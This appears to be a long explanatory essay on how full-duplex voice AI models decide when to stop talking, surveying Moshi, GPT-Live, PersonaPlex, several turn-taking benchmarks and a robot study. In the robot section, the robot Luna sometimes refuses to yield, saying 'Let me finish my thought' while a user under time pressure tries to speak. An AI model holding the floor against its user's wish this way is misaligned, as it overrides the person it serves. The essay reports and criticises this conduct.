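OpenAI has published little about how GPT-Live works internally, but the general method is known from earlier models such as Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. Moshi divides time into 80-millisecond steps and represents the sound in each step as a small set of numbers called tokens. *RetroThinker* (2026) explains that Moshi works on three parallel streams: the user's sound, its own sound, and a text version of what it is saying. At every step, it takes in all three, predicts the next piece of its text, and uses that to predict eight tokens of its own sound. A spoken word usually lasts several steps, so most positions in the text stream contain only padding.

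What Moshi learns to estimate can be written as

$$P(w_t, a_t \mid w_{<t},\, a_{<t},\, u_{<t})$$

Here $w_t$ and $a_t$ are Moshi's text and sound at step $t$. The terms after the bar are its earlier text $w_{<t}$, its earlier sound $a_{<t}$, and the user's sound so far, $u_{<t}$. No term represents a turn, and *WavChat* (2024), a survey of such systems, notes that Moshi does not explicitly model turns. Silence is one of the sounds Moshi can produce, so it stops talking when the user's speech makes silence a more likely continuation than the rest of its sentence, and otherwise keeps talking.

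*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives Moshi's response delay as 160 milliseconds in theory and about 200 in practice, close to the average gap between human speakers. But when Xia and colleagues tested Moshi on interruptions, it took an average of two and a half seconds to stop talking. The architecture lets a model stop within a fraction of a second, but only training can teach it when to stop. OpenAI does not explain in its accounts of GPT-Live how the model learned when to yield.

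In May 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines announced a model that cuts time into longer pieces. The company's *Interaction Models* describes "micro-turns", in which the model repeatedly processes 200 milliseconds of input and generates 200 milliseconds of output in a single sequence. A language model is always either reading or writing, so, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out, such a model never listens and speaks at the same instant. It switches between the two fast enough to hold a conversation, and its output is mostly silence while the user is talking.

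The model can take silences and overlaps into account because the sequence includes them. Thinking Machines argues that this is better than using a detector, which is much less intelligent than the model it controls. The company also expects turn-taking to improve as models grow, whereas a hand-built detector would fall behind. However, the company acknowledges that its larger models were still too slow to run this way. This matters because understanding an interruption better is of little use if the model takes a second longer to react.

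The length of the slices matters for the same reason. *D2* (2026) describes a way to make half-duplex speech models full-duplex, and tests one such model with several slice lengths. The average delay after an interruption was 0.40 seconds with 80-millisecond slices and 1.30 seconds with 1,040-millisecond slices, although the model's replies were rated slightly higher with the longer slices (4.84 out of 5, compared with 4.56).

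### "Mhm" and "wait, no"

Suppose an assistant is saying "The express leaves Central station at ten past the hour" at three words a second, with no network delay, and the user starts to speak just after "Central". The user says either "mhm", which lasts 0.4 seconds, or "wait, no", which lasts 0.6 seconds.

In the first example, the system's detector needs 0.2 seconds of speech to react and half a second of silence to decide that a turn is over. At 0.2 seconds it can't distinguish "mhm" from "wait", so in either case the server cancels the answer and playback stops mid-word. This works very well if the user was saying "wait, no", because the system stops faster than most people would.

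If the user was saying "mhm", the assistant has stopped for no reason. The user finishes at 0.4 seconds, but the detector waits until 0.9 seconds to mark the turn as over. The speech model starts working on a reply to "mhm" only after that. By then the user has heard nothing for 0.7 seconds, and may now hear the sentence about the express from the beginning again.

For a full-duplex model, assume slices of 200 milliseconds, as in Thinking Machines' design. OpenAI has not given a figure for GPT-Live. A well-trained model might behave like this:

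| Time since the user began | User says "mhm" | User says "wait, no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | The model has received "m". It produces the rest of "station". | The model has received "way". It produces the rest of "station". |
| 0.4 s | It has received a soft, complete "mhm". It goes on to "at". | It has received "wait". It produces silence. |
| 0.6 s | The user is quiet. It goes on to "ten". | It has received "wait, no". It produces silence. |
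| 0.8 s | The user is quiet. It continues the sentence. | The user is quiet. It waits in case there is more, or asks, "Sorry, which station?" |

The full-duplex model takes 0.4 seconds to stop when the user says "wait, no", twice as long as the detector but about as long as people take to settle most overlaps. In return, the user can say "mhm" without interrupting it. The sound also stays in the model's context as a sign that the user has followed the explanation so far.

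The model can revise its decision with each slice, so it may keep talking through the "mm" of "Mm, no" and stop once it receives the "no". The full-duplex design also makes it possible for the model to adapt to a remark like "from North station" mid-turn, which it couldn't do if a detector stopped it for any speech.

The architecture doesn't force any of these outcomes, though. The same model could stop talking at "mhm" or keep talking through "wait, no", depending on what it has learned.

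### Asking a model to stop

Developers who build on GPT-Live influence its turn-taking mainly by writing instructions, as they do with its tone. The starter template in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* includes an "Interruption policy", which tells the model to stop speaking and listen when the user interrupts. The policy for a sample brainstorming partner is closer to human practice. It tells the model to yield at once to a new idea, a correction or "wait", but to treat a brief "mm-hmm" as a sign to keep going.

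A developer can therefore ask the same model to yield almost unconditionally or to take turns roughly as people do. But even under the stricter instruction, the model still has to judge what counts as interrupting. OpenAI warns that instructions "do not provide precise control over when it stops speaking" and that the model may keep talking briefly after an interruption. It advises developers to test short words like "stop" and "wait", as well as longer requests, with the voice they have chosen.

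*VoiceChat-TTS* (2026), a speech synthesiser trained to fall silent when it receives an interruption signal, gives some idea of how a learned stop differs from a forced one. Its developers sent the signal when the user began to speak in each of 200 test recordings. They tested the synthesiser with its training alone, and again with its output also replaced by silence. The trained response was already reliable, but forcing silence removed much of the speech that remained after the interruption. The task was easier than GPT-Live's, because GPT-Live also has to recognise the interruption itself.

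Learned behaviour can also change during a conversation. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) found that another full-duplex model, PersonaPlex, became less responsive in long sessions. It got even worse when the researchers used GPT-Live to play a user who interrupted and gave backchannels. This doesn't show that GPT-Live has the same weakness, but a test of a few minutes would miss this kind of failure.

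A fixed rule guarantees that the system stops when the detector fires, but the detector can miss speech, as the one at US West did. Still, an engineer can measure how often a detector fails at each setting by playing it thousands of recordings. There is far more to test with a model, because whether it yields may depend on what it is saying, how the developer worded the instructions and how long the call has lasted.

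People who run a full-duplex model themselves can override its choice of when to speak. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) notes that inserting a particular marker into Moshi's text stream forces it to start speaking. Developers who use GPT-Live over the internet have less control. Their apps have no command that cancels a response, according to LiveKit, whose framework connects apps to the model. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* tells developers moving from the older system to remove the commands that triggered the model's turns, because GPT-Live decides when to speak.

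An app can still send the model an urgent instruction. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* gives an example that begins "Stop speaking immediately", and notes that such instructions can interrupt speech in progress. The app receives confirmation that the instruction was delivered, but this doesn't prove that the model has stopped speaking. To ensure that the user hears nothing more, the app has to mute the outgoing audio and discard any audio waiting to play. Muting the microphone only prevents the model from hearing the user.

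LiveKit says "you can't stop the model", but an app can stop playing its audio. To do this automatically whenever the user speaks, a developer has to add a separate voice activity detector, the component that OpenAI took out. LiveKit switches off its usual detector for GPT-Live, and without a replacement the assistant talks until the model stops on its own. But the added detector also stops the assistant when the user only says "mhm". A stop button that mutes playback would avoid those false stops.

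Either way, the model doesn't detect that the user has stopped hearing it. GPT-Live's record still contains everything the model said while muted, and developers can't delete that part, though they could in the older system. The model may then refer to something the user never heard. A similar mismatch led the freight agents to register deals that the haulier had not agreed to.

An app can also end the conversation by closing the session. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* explains that moderation can cut off the rest of the assistant's speech or end the session, so OpenAI has kept a fixed stop outside the model for its own safety checks. But a user who says "stop" has to rely on the model itself to stop talking, and any task it has delegated continues even after it goes quiet.

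### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's evidence that people prefer the new design comes from its own evaluations. In matched conversations of five to ten minutes, raters compared the two GPT-Live models with Advanced Voice Mode. They judged turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and naturalness, and said which they preferred overall. OpenAI reports that the raters "strongly preferred" GPT-Live. It doesn't say who they were, how many took part or how large the margin was.

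Even a large margin would not show that people like the way GPT-Live yields when interrupted. OpenAI had also improved the voices and given the model help from a stronger model, so raters may have been responding to better sound or better answers. Advanced Voice Mode tended to jump in when users paused to think. A model that fixed only this fault would have scored better on turn-taking and interruptions, whatever it did when a user spoke over it. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of yielding by comparing two versions of GPT-Live that differed only in how they responded to interruptions.

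Customers' reports have the same limitation. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live to developers in September 2026, it cited a benchmark gain of 30 percentage points and an early evaluation by Speak, a language-teaching company. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), Speak's tutor interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less than turn-based systems did. Yelp, which uses the model to answer restaurants' phones, said that callers had begun to speak in fuller, more natural sentences. Yelp gave no figures, but if it is right, people adjust how they talk to a machine according to how the machine takes turns. The evidence on whether they then talk differently to other people comes from other researchers.

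OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) does not address that question. It reports tests of how the models respond to users in areas such as self-harm, violence, sexual content and emotional reliance. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 on difficult prompts drawn from real use, compared with 0.88 for its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. These scores rate the model's replies, so they would not show a change in how users behave. OpenAI also plans to monitor emotional reliance now that the model is in use. In 2024 it had raised emotional reliance and social norms in the same passage, but the 2026 system card does not discuss social norms.

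The behaviour that prompted the remark has since changed. Almost any sound from the user could interrupt Advanced Voice Mode, while GPT-Live may keep talking through some sounds. OpenAI said it chose the new design for speed and natural conversation, and did not present it as a remedy for bad manners. Anyone who wants to test the 2024 guess will need to record which voice mode people used and how often it stopped when they interrupted.

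## People and a speech model given the same interruptions

Lu and colleagues at Besimple AI used a test called Duplex Cue to check whether a full-duplex model yields when a person would. They took recordings in which a listener talked over a speaker, noted how the speaker responded, and then put the model in the speaker's place just before the listener started talking.

### How often a listener wants the floor

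The recordings contain 80 unscripted English conversations among 39 people, totaling 20.32 hours. Software found 10,478 places where one person began speaking during or just after the other's speech. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, checked the timed transcripts and rejected three quarters of these, mostly because nobody clearly held the floor or because the speaker had reached a natural stopping point. That left 2,591 "cues", in which the listener spoke while the speaker was mid-thought. The model classed 1,896 of them as backchannels, 361 as collaborative contributions and 334 as interruptions.

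Suppose an assistant had been in the speaker's place each time and had stopped at every sound. The share of its stops that were for someone who had not claimed the floor would have been

(1,896 + 361) / 2,591 = 87 per cent.

A system that stopped whenever the listener made a sound would have broken off about 128 times in an hour of conversation, or once every 28 seconds. Only about 16 of those stops would have been for interruptions. Under Raux and Eskenazi's cost rule, a system that detects only that the listener has made a sound should stop only if talking over an interruption is nearly seven times as bad as stopping unnecessarily.

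The 87 per cent figure holds up fairly well against labelling errors. A human reviewer checked 60 cues and disagreed with 11 labels, mostly over whether a cue was a collaborative contribution or an interruption, but the mistakes went both ways and nearly cancel out. The language model also discarded 581 cues as too ambiguous to label. If all of them were interruptions, the share would fall to 71 per cent. Someone who thinks an assistant should stop for a correction would count only the backchannels, which are 73 per cent of the cues. The larger uncertainty is whether people say "mhm" to a machine as often as they do to each other.

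### Putting a model in the speaker's place

For the comparison, human reviewers listened to a larger pool of cues and confirmed 300, with 100 of each kind. The model was PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA built on Moshi. It continues from the sound of both speakers so far, in Moshi's 80-millisecond steps, so the researchers could give it a past that wasn't its own. For each cue they did the following:

1. They converted the speaker's recorded voice into a stock synthetic voice, because they had promised participants not to clone anyone.
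2. They gave PersonaPlex up to two minutes of the conversation before the cue. The listener's voice went in as the sound the model was hearing, and the speaker's converted voice went in as the sound the model had been making.
3. They stopped supplying the speaker's voice 80 milliseconds before the listener's first word. The model now had to carry on the sentence itself.
4. They kept playing the listener's side of the recording for ten seconds and saved whatever the model produced.

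GPT-6 Astra then read transcripts of the human and model responses without knowing what kind of cue each one followed. It labelled a response "continued" if the speaker went on as if nobody had spoken, "adapted" if the speaker kept the floor but responded to the remark, and "yielded" if the speaker gave up the floor.

PersonaPlex was not speaking at the start of 86 of the 300 cues, although the person it replaced had been mid-sentence one step earlier. The researchers kept the 208 cues where both the person and the model were speaking and both responses were clear enough to label.

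| Listener's cue | Who responded | Continued | Adapted | Yielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backchannel (81) | People | 58 (71.6%) | 19 (23.5%) | 4 (4.9%) |
| | PersonaPlex | 57 (70.4%) | 17 (21.0%) | 7 (8.6%) |
| Collaborative contribution (66) | People | 15 (22.7%) | 45 (68.2%) | 6 (9.1%) |
| | PersonaPlex | 28 (42.4%) | 23 (34.8%) | 15 (22.7%) |
| Interruption (61) | People | 9 (14.8%) | 28 (45.9%) | 24 (39.3%) |
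| | PersonaPlex | 10 (16.4%) | 20 (32.8%) | 31 (50.8%) |

The model handled backchannels almost exactly as people did. The clearest difference was in collaborative contributions, where people adapted about twice as often. Only the person adapted in 25 cases, and only the model did in 3. If both had been equally likely to adapt and the cases were independent, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 30,000 tries.

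In one such case, a listener began to ask whether a proposed stopping time worked. The person speaking confirmed it before the question was over and kept talking. PersonaPlex, given the same interruption, stopped mid-phrase and spoke again only when the listener had finished. Sometimes the person was the one who stopped. When a listener asked which date field the speaker meant, the person stopped mid-word, stayed silent for the three seconds the question took, and then answered. PersonaPlex finished its clause and began answering while the listener was still asking.

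When interrupted, the model yielded more often than people did, but this difference could easily be chance. The model alone yielded in 17 cases and the person alone in 10, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if both were equally likely to yield. More notably, they agreed on when to yield only slightly more often than expected by chance. They made the same choice in 34 of the 61 cases, and would have agreed in about 30 if both had yielded at random at their actual rates. Two people in the same position might also disagree, but Lu and colleagues had no second person to compare.

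### How far to trust the comparison

Some of the gap on collaborative contributions comes from how the researchers labelled the cues. The reviewers could see how the speaker had responded to a remark when they decided whether it was a contribution or an interruption. A remark that the speaker took up smoothly looks more like a contribution, which raises the human rate of adapting but not the model's. "Adapted" was also the hardest response to label. A human reviewer agreed with GPT-6 Astra on 76 per cent of responses overall, but on only 69 per cent of those it had labelled "adapted".

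The label also covers very different behaviour. A speaker counts as adapting whether they answer the listener's question and move on or just say "yeah, yeah" and carry on regardless. The 45.9 per cent who adapted to interruptions may include many speakers of both kinds.

PersonaPlex may have yielded by accident in some trials. In the stopping-time example, it broke off 0.06 seconds after the listener began, before it had received one full step of the question. Lu and colleagues suggest running the model with no cue to see what it does. The backchannel trials are a rough version of that check. The model yielded in fewer than 9 per cent of them, so accidental silences probably explain only a small part of the 50.8 per cent.

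The recorded listener also couldn't react to the model. Where the original speaker gave way, the listener's track contains a full turn, which makes the model more likely to give way too. A ten-second window misses anyone who yielded later. The researchers had also favoured cues with clear overlap and few other remarks from the listener, so the percentages don't describe conversation in general.

The study tested one model, in English, with one attempt per cue. PersonaPlex was not told it was an assistant, so the test shows how well it could stand in for one of two people chatting, but does not show how a commercial assistant would treat its user.

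### How benchmarks score a response

Lu and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks treat yielding promptly as the correct response to an interruption. By that standard, people failed 37 of the 61 times. The criticism applies more to some benchmarks than to others.

*Full-Duplex-Bench* (2025), the most widely used benchmark, tests how a model handles pauses, backchannels, ordinary changes of turn and interruptions. Its main measure is the takeover rate, which is how often the model takes the turn. The rate should be low when the user pauses for thought and high after the user interrupts. According to *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026), the interruption test also scores how soon the model replies and the quality of the reply, as judged by a language model. None of these three measures captures how quickly the model stops talking.

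Scores on this first version are now close to the maximum. In October 2026, *D2* reported that PersonaPlex took over the turn after 95.0 per cent of interruptions and its own best model after 99.5 per cent. BayLing-Duplex scored 100 per cent even though it took over five seconds to reply. PersonaPlex's 95 per cent doesn't contradict the 50.8 per cent in Duplex Cue, because the benchmark measures whether the model replies to a new request, whereas Duplex Cue measures whether it gives up its turn to someone who wants it.

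The same models were bad at waiting. PersonaPlex stayed quiet through only 31.9 per cent of users' pauses, and *D2*'s best model through 21.3 per cent at its fastest setting. A model can therefore score very well on interruptions by being quick to reply. Some newer designs do better. In *An LLM Is All You Need*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) describe a model that must produce a special symbol to take or yield the floor. They report that it was the least likely of the open-source systems they compared to start speaking during a pause.

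A second version goes further into overlap. Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025), in *FULL-DUPLEX-BENCH V1.5*, ask a model a question, wait until it is answering, and then play one of four sounds over it: a new request from the user, a backchannel, the user talking to someone else, or a stranger's voice in the background. A language model reads what the system says after the sound has ended and sorts it into four categories:

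- "respond", if it addresses what the user said during the overlap
- "resume", if it ignores the overlap and carries on
- "uncertain", if it says that it didn't catch something
- "unknown", if it is silent or says something unrelated

Software separately measures how long the system took to stop and how long it then took to speak again.

In 2025 the five systems tested showed two broad styles. OpenAI's GPT-4o stopped within about a quarter of a second whatever it heard. It responded to 78 per cent of interruptions, but also to 93 per cent of background voices. Amazon's Nova Sonic kept talking through 98 per cent of background voices and 98 per cent of backchannels, but also through 71 per cent of interruptions. Lin and colleagues recommend yielding quickly for emergency calls and speaking more steadily for navigation or public announcements, without saying that either style is correct.

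By late 2026 a single system could respond to most interruptions and also resume speaking after most backchannels. In *DiffuPlex* (2026), two versions of a new model responded to 95 and 96 per cent of interruptions and resumed after 92 and 91 per cent of backchannels. The model they were built from had resumed after only 74 per cent of backchannels. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a separate turn-taking component that responded successfully to 98 per cent of interruptions when it could act before the user had finished, and to 89 per cent when it had to wait for the whole request. Acting early also cut its average decision time from 3.4 seconds to 1.3.

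But the four sounds don't include collaborative contributions, which were slightly more common than interruptions in Lu and colleagues' recordings. Suppose the assistant is explaining the train from Central and the user says "from North station". While the user is still finishing, the assistant says "North, sorry, quarter past", and then it goes on to describe the platform. Duplex Cue would count this as adapting. The second version of *Full-Duplex-Bench* looks only at what comes after the overlap, so it could record that the assistant ignored the user and resumed.

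*TurnBench* (2026) argues more broadly that each full-duplex benchmark defines backchannels and interruptions in its own way, without drawing on research into conversation. It compares 14 systems using common definitions. The strongest system, which predicts who will be speaking next, detected 94.5 per cent of interruptions but typically took about a second, more than twice as long as people take to resolve most overlaps.

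### A benchmark whose callers rarely say "mhm"

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a customer service benchmark, comes closest to requiring voice agents to yield to every interruption. It had agents handle 278 tasks, such as exchanging an order, for a simulated caller. An agent makes an error if it is still talking two seconds after the caller interrupts. It also makes an error if it stops within a second of a backchannel, a cough or a remark to someone else, so an agent that stops for everything also scores poorly.

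OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 reacted to almost every sound. It scored 100 per cent for reacting when it should and 6 per cent for ignoring sounds it should have ignored. On the same measures, Google's agent scored 69 and 54 per cent, and xAI's scored 83 and 57. In the retail tasks, adding interruptions, backchannels, coughs and side remarks reduced the OpenAI agent's success rate from 71 to 57 per cent. False stops may not explain that drop, because Google's agent fell from 45 to 33 per cent although it was much better at ignoring irrelevant sounds. The xAI agent's success rate rose from 48 to 52 per cent.

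The definitions can also penalise sensible behaviour. In a conversation that Ray and colleagues annotate, the agent finds a jigsaw puzzle on the caller's order, asks "Is that the one?" and starts to say that it can exchange the puzzle. The caller says, "Yeah, that's it," and the agent finishes its sentence. Ray and colleagues label this an interruption that the agent didn't yield to. But the caller was answering the agent's question, and the agent was already acting on the answer. Lu and colleagues would probably have called the caller's remark a collaborative contribution.

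In *Prompts versus Rules*, Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) checked how the simulated callers behaved. In 20 conversations containing 346 agent turns, the callers interrupted 219 times and gave 13 backchannels, or about 17 interruptions for every backchannel. The people in Duplex Cue gave between five and six backchannels for every interruption, so the ratios differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Some of the difference may come from comparing service calls with friendly conversation, and Wang and colleagues had no recordings of human callers to compare with.

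The simulator's instructions explain much of this. Every two seconds, one language model decides whether the caller has heard enough to reply, and if so the caller cuts in. Another decides whether the caller should say "mm-hmm", and its instructions include "When in doubt, say NO". If both choose to speak, the caller interrupts. Since backchannels are so rare, an agent that stops for every one loses little time on its tasks. Developers who tune an agent for task success against these callers could end up with one that stops far too easily for real people.

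A simulated caller can behave differently. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, GPT-Live-1 played the user and was told to give frequent backchannels and to interrupt. It gave 3.9 backchannels and attempted 0.9 interruptions per minute. Both rates are well above those in Lu and colleagues' recordings, but the ratio between them is much closer to the ratio there. But the researchers classed anything up to a second long as a backchannel, so a quick "wait, no" would have counted as one.

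### What the model does with an interruption

An assistant that stops at the right moment can still mishandle what the user said. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with interruptions that changed the task. One language model planned each conversation, another wrote the user's lines, and a synthetic voice read them out. The interruption always came at a fixed delay after the assistant started speaking. Human reviewers then wrote a list of requirements for each response, and an assistant passed only if its response met all of them.

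Modi and colleagues describe three main ways assistants fail when interrupted. In "contextual inertia", the assistant acknowledges the new information but doesn't use it, as when it recommends a caffeinated drink after the user rules out caffeine. In "interruption amnesia", it loses something established earlier. One assistant had been giving times in two time zones, as asked, but stopped without saying so after the user's next interruption. In "objective displacement", the assistant answers the interruption and abandons the original request. One user asked for a comparison of regulations, then for one more detail to go with it, and got only the detail.

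| Assistant | Passed, of 200 conversations | Contextual inertia | Interruption amnesia | Objective displacement | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5% | 42 | 39 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-realtime (August 2025) | 45.0% | 29 | 45 | 35 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 26.5% | 73 | 53 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 16.5% | 38 | 65 | 64 | 0 |

No assistant passed more than half the conversations. The assistants would probably do better in ordinary use, because the benchmark included only conversations that an automatic check found at least one of the four had failed. The test also predates GPT-Live.

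To find out how much the interruptions contributed to the failures, Modi and colleagues reran 48 conversations with the new information arriving after the assistant had finished speaking. Failures across the four assistants fell from 92 to 55. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since conversations chosen because an assistant had failed would tend to go better on a second try. But the three types of failure suggest that interruptions cause difficulty, particularly when the assistant has to combine an unfinished task with a new instruction.

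The results also bear on the claim that an assistant loses nothing by being cut off. In 333 of the 527 failures, the assistant dropped the original request or forgot something the user had established earlier. The user can ask again only if they notice the omission, and an assistant that forgets to mention a second time zone may give no sign that anything is missing.

### From what people do to what a machine should do

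A designer who wants an assistant to behave like the people in Duplex Cue might make it continue through backchannels, adapt to collaborative contributions and yield to interruptions. The people responded this way in only 127 of the 208 cases (61 per cent). Choosing the most common human response to each kind of cue, which means adapting to interruptions instead of yielding, raises the match only to 63 per cent. In the other cases, people were presumably responding to things the categories leave out, such as how close they were to finishing or how urgent the other person sounded. Schegloff's work on overlap gives reasons to expect this, since speakers adjust to each other syllable by syllable.

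To behave like people, an assistant would have to yield to the same interruptions they do, not just match the human percentages. An assistant that yielded at random to 39 per cent of interruptions would have the human rate, but it would be as likely to talk over "that's the wrong address" as over a joke. PersonaPlex barely did better than chance at yielding to the same interruptions as people.

Even a model that matched people perfectly would copy the rude speakers as well as the considerate ones. A better test would ask the listeners whether they minded, or look at what they did next. A listener who got a quick answer would probably let the speaker continue, but one who got a "yeah, yeah" might repeat the point, speak louder or give up.

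An assistant also has a reason to yield to interruptions more often than people do. The people in the recordings were sharing their own stories and opinions, and had some right to finish them. An assistant normally speaks for the user's benefit, so if the user has heard enough, it has little reason to go on unless it still has a warning to give.

That argument doesn't apply to backchannels or most collaborative contributions. In those cases, the user wants the assistant to continue its answer or improve it, so following the human pattern also serves the user.

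When a user interrupts, the assistant has to consider what the user wants as well as whether they want the floor. If the user asks which platform the train leaves from, an assistant that answers at once and then continues what it was saying may serve them better than one that falls silent and waits. If the user says "stop", the assistant has to stop talking, regardless of how often people yield to one another.

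## A robot that says "Let me finish my thought"

A voice assistant can follow human turn-taking for most overlaps in speech and still have a word that always stops it. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (Cao, Moon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot built this way at Johns Hopkins University. The robot sorts what the user says by intent and responds roughly as a person would, but it stops talking immediately when it hears its name or "stop".

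Felix Gervits and Matthias Scheutz had taken a related approach in 2018. Their model, which they ran on a small humanoid robot, used timing, the dialogue so far and the robot's goals to decide how to resolve overlapping speech. They compared its choices with recordings of people doing a task together and found that it could reproduce many of the most common human responses. Cao and colleagues wanted to see what happened when live users interrupted.

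### When speakers gave way

Before writing any rules, Cao and colleagues coded 246 interruptions in fifteen popular YouTube videos. Five were discussions, five were clips from Jimmy Fallon's talk show, and five were press briefings by Jen Psaki, then the White House press secretary. They use "interruption" broadly, to include agreement, offers of help and clarifying questions. Their "disruptive" category covers attempts to take the floor, such as disagreeing or changing the subject.

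| What the listener did | Discussions (held / yielded) | Talk shows (held / yielded) | Press briefings (held / yielded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 26 / 1 | 48 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Offered help | 7 / 4 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Asked for clarification | 5 / 3 | 8 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Disrupted | 19 / 41 | 37 / 17 | 7 / 7 |

Speakers facing a disruptive interruption held the floor 63 times and yielded 65 times, but they yielded about two thirds of the time in discussions and about one third of the time on the talk show. A robot that copied how people respond in one setting would behave wrongly in the other.

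Cao and colleagues suggest that people yielded in the debates because opinions were polarised, whereas talk-show guests and hosts could keep talking because interrupting is more acceptable there. Power alone doesn't explain the pattern, since a press secretary controls the briefing and still yielded half the time, although 14 cases are too few to conclude much from. All of these speakers were also performing for an audience. One person coded the videos, and a second checked a tenth of them.

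Speakers held the floor in three ways: they ignored the interruption, repeated the few words that the overlap had covered and went on, or said outright that they wanted to finish. They were more likely to say so when someone interrupted early in their turn or kept trying. Speakers acknowledged the other person mostly by nodding or looking at them, and only 13 times in words. A robot with a head can also nod or look at someone, but a phone or a smart speaker has to say something, which makes holding the floor much more conspicuous.

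### The robot's rules

The robot, called Luna, has a cylindrical body, a head that can nod and a small screen for a face. When a user speaks over it, it works through the following rules:

1. If it has less than two seconds of planned speech left, it finishes.
2. Otherwise a language model, GPT-4o-mini, classifies the user's intent from the conversation so far and the time since the robot began its turn. If the user has agreed in one or two words, the robot treats this as a backchannel and continues from the last punctuation mark. After a longer agreement, it first nods and says something like "sure".
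3. If the user has offered help, it nods, says "yeah" or "thanks", and continues with what it had planned.
4. If the user has asked for clarification, it answers and then continues.
5. If the user has disrupted it within five seconds of the start of its turn, it says that it wants to finish, summarises the rest and then yields.
6. If the disruption comes later, it yields at once and responds to what the user said.

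The user can override all six by saying "Luna" or "stop", which makes the robot yield immediately, even if it has only a second of speech left. Cao and colleagues added this because earlier research had found that people often want more control and predictability with a machine than with another person. That reason is about what users like, which is separate from the argument from human oversight.

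Suppose an assistant with these rules is three seconds into an answer about trains when the user says, "I've found a taxi." It will say that it wants to finish, then summarise the timetable. If the user says, "Stop, I've found a taxi," it will fall silent. Three seconds later, "I've found a taxi" would have been enough to silence it. A user who doesn't know about the five-second rule would have trouble working out why the timing mattered.

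The rule's timing is based on the people in the videos, but the rule doesn't depend on whether the robot's point is worth hearing. In one of the paper's examples, a participant with a countdown running cuts in to suggest a pistol as a signalling device, just as the robot says, "You seem stressed!" The robot replies, "Let me finish my thought," and continues describing the benefits of taking a break. The speakers Schegloff studied competed to speak when their words would be useless a moment later, whereas the robot's advice could have waited until the participant finished.

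The third rule is also less cooperative than it sounds, because it doesn't change what the robot planned to say. If the user says "from North station" and the classifier labels this as help, the robot will thank them and carry on describing the train from Central.

### Twenty-one people and a talkative robot

Cao and colleagues tested the robot on 21 people aged 18 to 30, most of whom had used voice assistants only for simple commands. Each did two tasks with it. In one, they had five minutes to agree on seven of fifteen items that would help them survive in a desert. In the other, they prepared a short presentation on whether the US federal government should abolish capital punishment, and the robot argued against whatever position they took.

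The researchers designed the sessions to provoke interruptions. In each task the robot spoke twice for about a minute, first to introduce itself and read disclaimers, and again three and a half minutes in to tell an unrelated story or fun facts. They also gave it a feminine name and voice, partly because earlier research had found that people interrupt women more.

Participants interrupted 121 times in about three and a half hours, and 92 of those interruptions were disruptive. Cao and colleagues set aside ten that never reached the system, half of them because of a network fault. Two coders then judged whether the robot had responded effectively to the person without the conversation breaking down. By that standard it succeeded in 104 of the remaining 111 cases, or 94 per cent. Sorting those cases by what the robot did gives a more useful picture:

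| What the robot did | Times | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at its name or "stop" | 43 | 43 |
| Stopped at once for other speech | 20 | 19 |
| Finished its last two seconds | 13 | 13 |
| Continued, with or without an acknowledgement | 19 | 13 |
| Answered a question, then continued | 10 | 10 |
| Said it wanted to finish, then wrapped up | 5 | 5 |
| Asked the user to repeat, after a software error | 1 | 1 |

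The robot asked to finish its thought only five times. In 63 of the 111 cases it simply stopped talking, which failed once. In 19 cases it carried on with what it had been saying, and this failed six times.

In four of those six failures, the robot mistook the user's attempt to take the turn for agreement or help and kept talking. All four users tried again and succeeded. In the other two, it classified the remark correctly but misjudged how much it had already said, which it estimated from its average speaking rate. It once resumed with "It can be used as a shelter" although the user had not heard it say "parachute".

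The reserved words, which are meant to make the robot stop talking, were not perfectly reliable either. Participants used a reserved word in 47 interruptions, and the speech recogniser missed it in four. In two of those cases the robot was nearly done and finished its sentence, and in the other two it mistook the remark for agreement and kept talking.

### What participants said

Of the 18 participants who remembered interrupting the robot, 14 said interrupting it was easy or they were generally satisfied with how it responded. Four found it hard, one because of the network fault and three because they wanted the robot always to yield immediately. One participant regarded the robot as a tool and said, "my speech should take precedence over anything it says".

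Some participants liked the reserved words because they gave them a predictable way to stop the robot, but others felt uncomfortable saying "Luna" or "stop" because it would be rude to do that to a person. One participant who used voice assistants every day began nearly every request with "Luna", and when interrupting would say the name and wait for silence before going on. Others did much the same. Cao and colleagues think that habits from commercial assistants kept these people from using the robot's more flexible rules. This doesn't show that people carry those habits into conversations with each other.

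People who experienced more failed interruptions felt less included in the discussion (a correlation of −0.43) and less satisfied with it (−0.35). Those figures are based on only seven failures, and something else could have caused both, such as a participant speaking unclearly or having a confused exchange with the robot. Cao and colleagues also report that the robot interrupted participants 47 times because it treated one second of silence as the end of their turn. Participants who felt unheard may have been thinking of those interruptions.

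### Would always stopping have done worse?

Success in this study means that the conversation kept working, not that the user preferred the robot's response to silence. Nobody in the study used a robot that always yielded. Instead, Cao and colleagues calculated how two simpler designs would have done on the same 111 interruptions. A robot that ignored users would have succeeded in 27 per cent of cases and one that always yielded in 85 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for their own robot.

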